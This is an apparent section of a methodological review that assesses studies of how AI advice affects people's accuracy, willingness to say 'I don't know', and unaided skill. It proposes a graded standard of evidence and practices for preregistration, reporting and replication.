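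How often people decline to answer also depends on how researchers ask and count. When participants had no AI and no money at stake, the rate ranged from 17% to 44% across experiments, and it was lowest when they had to rate their confidence after each answer. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know". A bored participant who would have left a blank could copy the AI's answer instead, which would lower the rate without changing how they judge uncertainty.

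For this plain form of AI advice, the experiments are evidence against three parts of the claim. People did not reject wrong advice, say "I don't know" when they should have, or keep their confidence in line with their accuracy. The experiments can't show how people would behave with an AI that is usually right, or whether any of these changes last after the advice stops.

### Varying the price of help

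In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse after losing AI help, which raises the question of whether heavier use causes more harm. People who use an AI heavily may differ in other ways from those who don't, so researchers need to randomly vary how much people use it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did this by changing the AI's price.

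One study analysed data from 124 people who used written clues to put six objects in order. Everyone solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. People were randomly assigned to one of three groups, two of which had access to AI. Solving a puzzle earned 1 point, and each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object but deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Both groups had the same tool, so they probably had similar expectations of it, although a larger deduction can make help seem more valuable.

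People made an average of 6.7 requests when help was cheap and 3.3 when it was expensive, though in a sample this small that difference could be due to chance. On the final unaided puzzles, accuracy did not differ reliably between the three groups (p = 0.91), but speed did. People who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had AI and 87 for those who had received expensive help. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 4 to 35 seconds for the gap between cheap help and no AI.

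This randomised comparison is the strongest part of the study. Disappointment at losing the AI is unlikely to explain the slower times on its own, because the group with expensive help lost it too and wasn't slower. The accuracy result is less informative than it looks, because Wu and colleagues didn't specify how much loss of accuracy they would tolerate. They also excluded eight people whose reports of AI use contradicted the logs, which probably removed people only from the groups with access to the AI.

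Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison between groups that weren't randomly assigned. People who asked for help went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who didn't ask. People who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help, and they would probably have been slower anyway. The 75 people who never asked also include all 42 who had no AI to ask.

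The same problem affects the finding that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working independently. Wu and colleagues adjusted for initial ability and describe the result as an association, which is fair. Someone who enjoys puzzles may persist longer and learn more, whatever the price of help. Researchers could test whether independent work causes the improvement by randomly assigning some people to wait before they can ask for help.

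The AI was always right, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected wrong advice.

### Claims that AI makes people think less

Evidence of harm needs the same scrutiny as evidence of benefit. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned 40 people to write an argumentative essay with or without ChatGPT. Participants then rated four statements about their engagement from 1 to 5, including "I put effort into thinking through the problem myself". The average rating was 2.95 with ChatGPT and 4.19 without it, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations.

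All the participants knew whether they had used ChatGPT. Their essay question was whether educational institutions should adopt AI tools, so they had spent up to half an hour thinking about the merits of AI before they rated its effect on them. A nocebo effect or a demand effect could have lowered the ratings in the ChatGPT group.

One of the statements also favours the group without AI. People who used ChatGPT could honestly disagree that they thought the problem through "myself", even if they considered its suggestions carefully. Georgiou acknowledges that self-reports may not capture how deeply people engaged. Participants also wrote essays, but the analysis compares only their ratings.

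The ratings can't show that these people's judgment got worse, though ChatGPT may well have reduced how much they thought, because it can supply ideas and phrasing they would otherwise have had to find. If a developer had used the same four statements to argue that a chatbot makes people think more, a careful reader would reject the evidence, and it is no stronger when the result is unfavourable. In a better test, both groups would write a second essay without AI, and scorers who don't know which group each writer was in would mark how well the essay deals with objections.

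### A graded standard of evidence

The standard below applies to each part of the claim separately, because a trial can provide excellent evidence about accuracy and none about whether people reject wrong advice.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratings by people who know their condition | How the tool feels to use |
| 2 | Random assignment and a scored outcome while people use the tool | What the tool and people's beliefs about it do together |
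| 3 | Random assignment and a scored unaided test | What people can do after losing the tool |
| 4 | The same, with a convincing sham and a measure of expectations in both groups | What the active ingredient adds |
| 5 | A preregistered trial of that kind, with an unaided follow-up weeks later, repeated by an independent team | Whether the effect lasts and other researchers can reproduce it |

Three of the studies above would get these grades:

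| Study | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Georgiou | 1 | Random assignment, but only ratings as an outcome |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 2, for wrong advice, "I don't know" and confidence | Scored outcomes in large samples, but no unaided test and no other label for the same answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, for unaided accuracy and speed | A randomised comparison and a test without AI, but no sham and no later follow-up |

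A grade describes the kind of question a study can answer, not how certain the answer is. Marcoccia and colleagues' result is much more certain than Wu and colleagues' because it is larger and appeared in five experiments. It still gets a lower grade because nobody in those experiments took a test after losing access to the AI.

For the argument checker to reach grade 4, researchers would need to compare it with a sham version that asks only what the passage says, and check that users of both expect the same benefit. They would also need a group with no tool, since the checker and the sham might both weaken people's judgment. For grade 5, they would also need to test people again several weeks later, and then people who didn't build the tool would need to repeat the whole trial.

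### Preregistration, reporting and replication

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting the data. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered four of their five experiments. In three of the four, they predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available. None of the three supported the prediction, and they reported that. Without a public plan, they could have left the prediction out and presented the results as if they had expected them. The accuracy results came from exploratory analyses, which usually warrant more caution, but the drop in accuracy was large in all three experiments.

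A plan for the argument checker should state the main part of the claim and the largest loss the researchers would tolerate. It should also specify the misleading questions they will plant, the rules for excluding participants, the question about expectations and the date of the follow-up.

The final report should cover every condition. Buçinca and colleagues tested nine designs but reported six, describing the other three as exploratory. Readers can't tell whether those three worked, which matters for estimating how often forcing steps help. Researchers should also publish their data and analysis code. With the data and code from Ghosh and colleagues' study, others could check whether the adjusted analysis reversed the outcome.

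For AI tools, researchers also need to report the date and the exact model, because a developer may replace the model before anyone can repeat the study. Newer models make different mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer chatbots their film questions in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. A replication that relied on a newer model's natural errors might have too few to test whether people reject wrong advice, so planting errors is safer.

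Repeating one's own study is useful, but it can repeat the study's weaknesses. All five of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments used the same six questions, so the drop in "I don't know" answers is well established for those questions but less certain for others. An independent team should recruit different participants and write new questions, including some on subjects people know a lot about.
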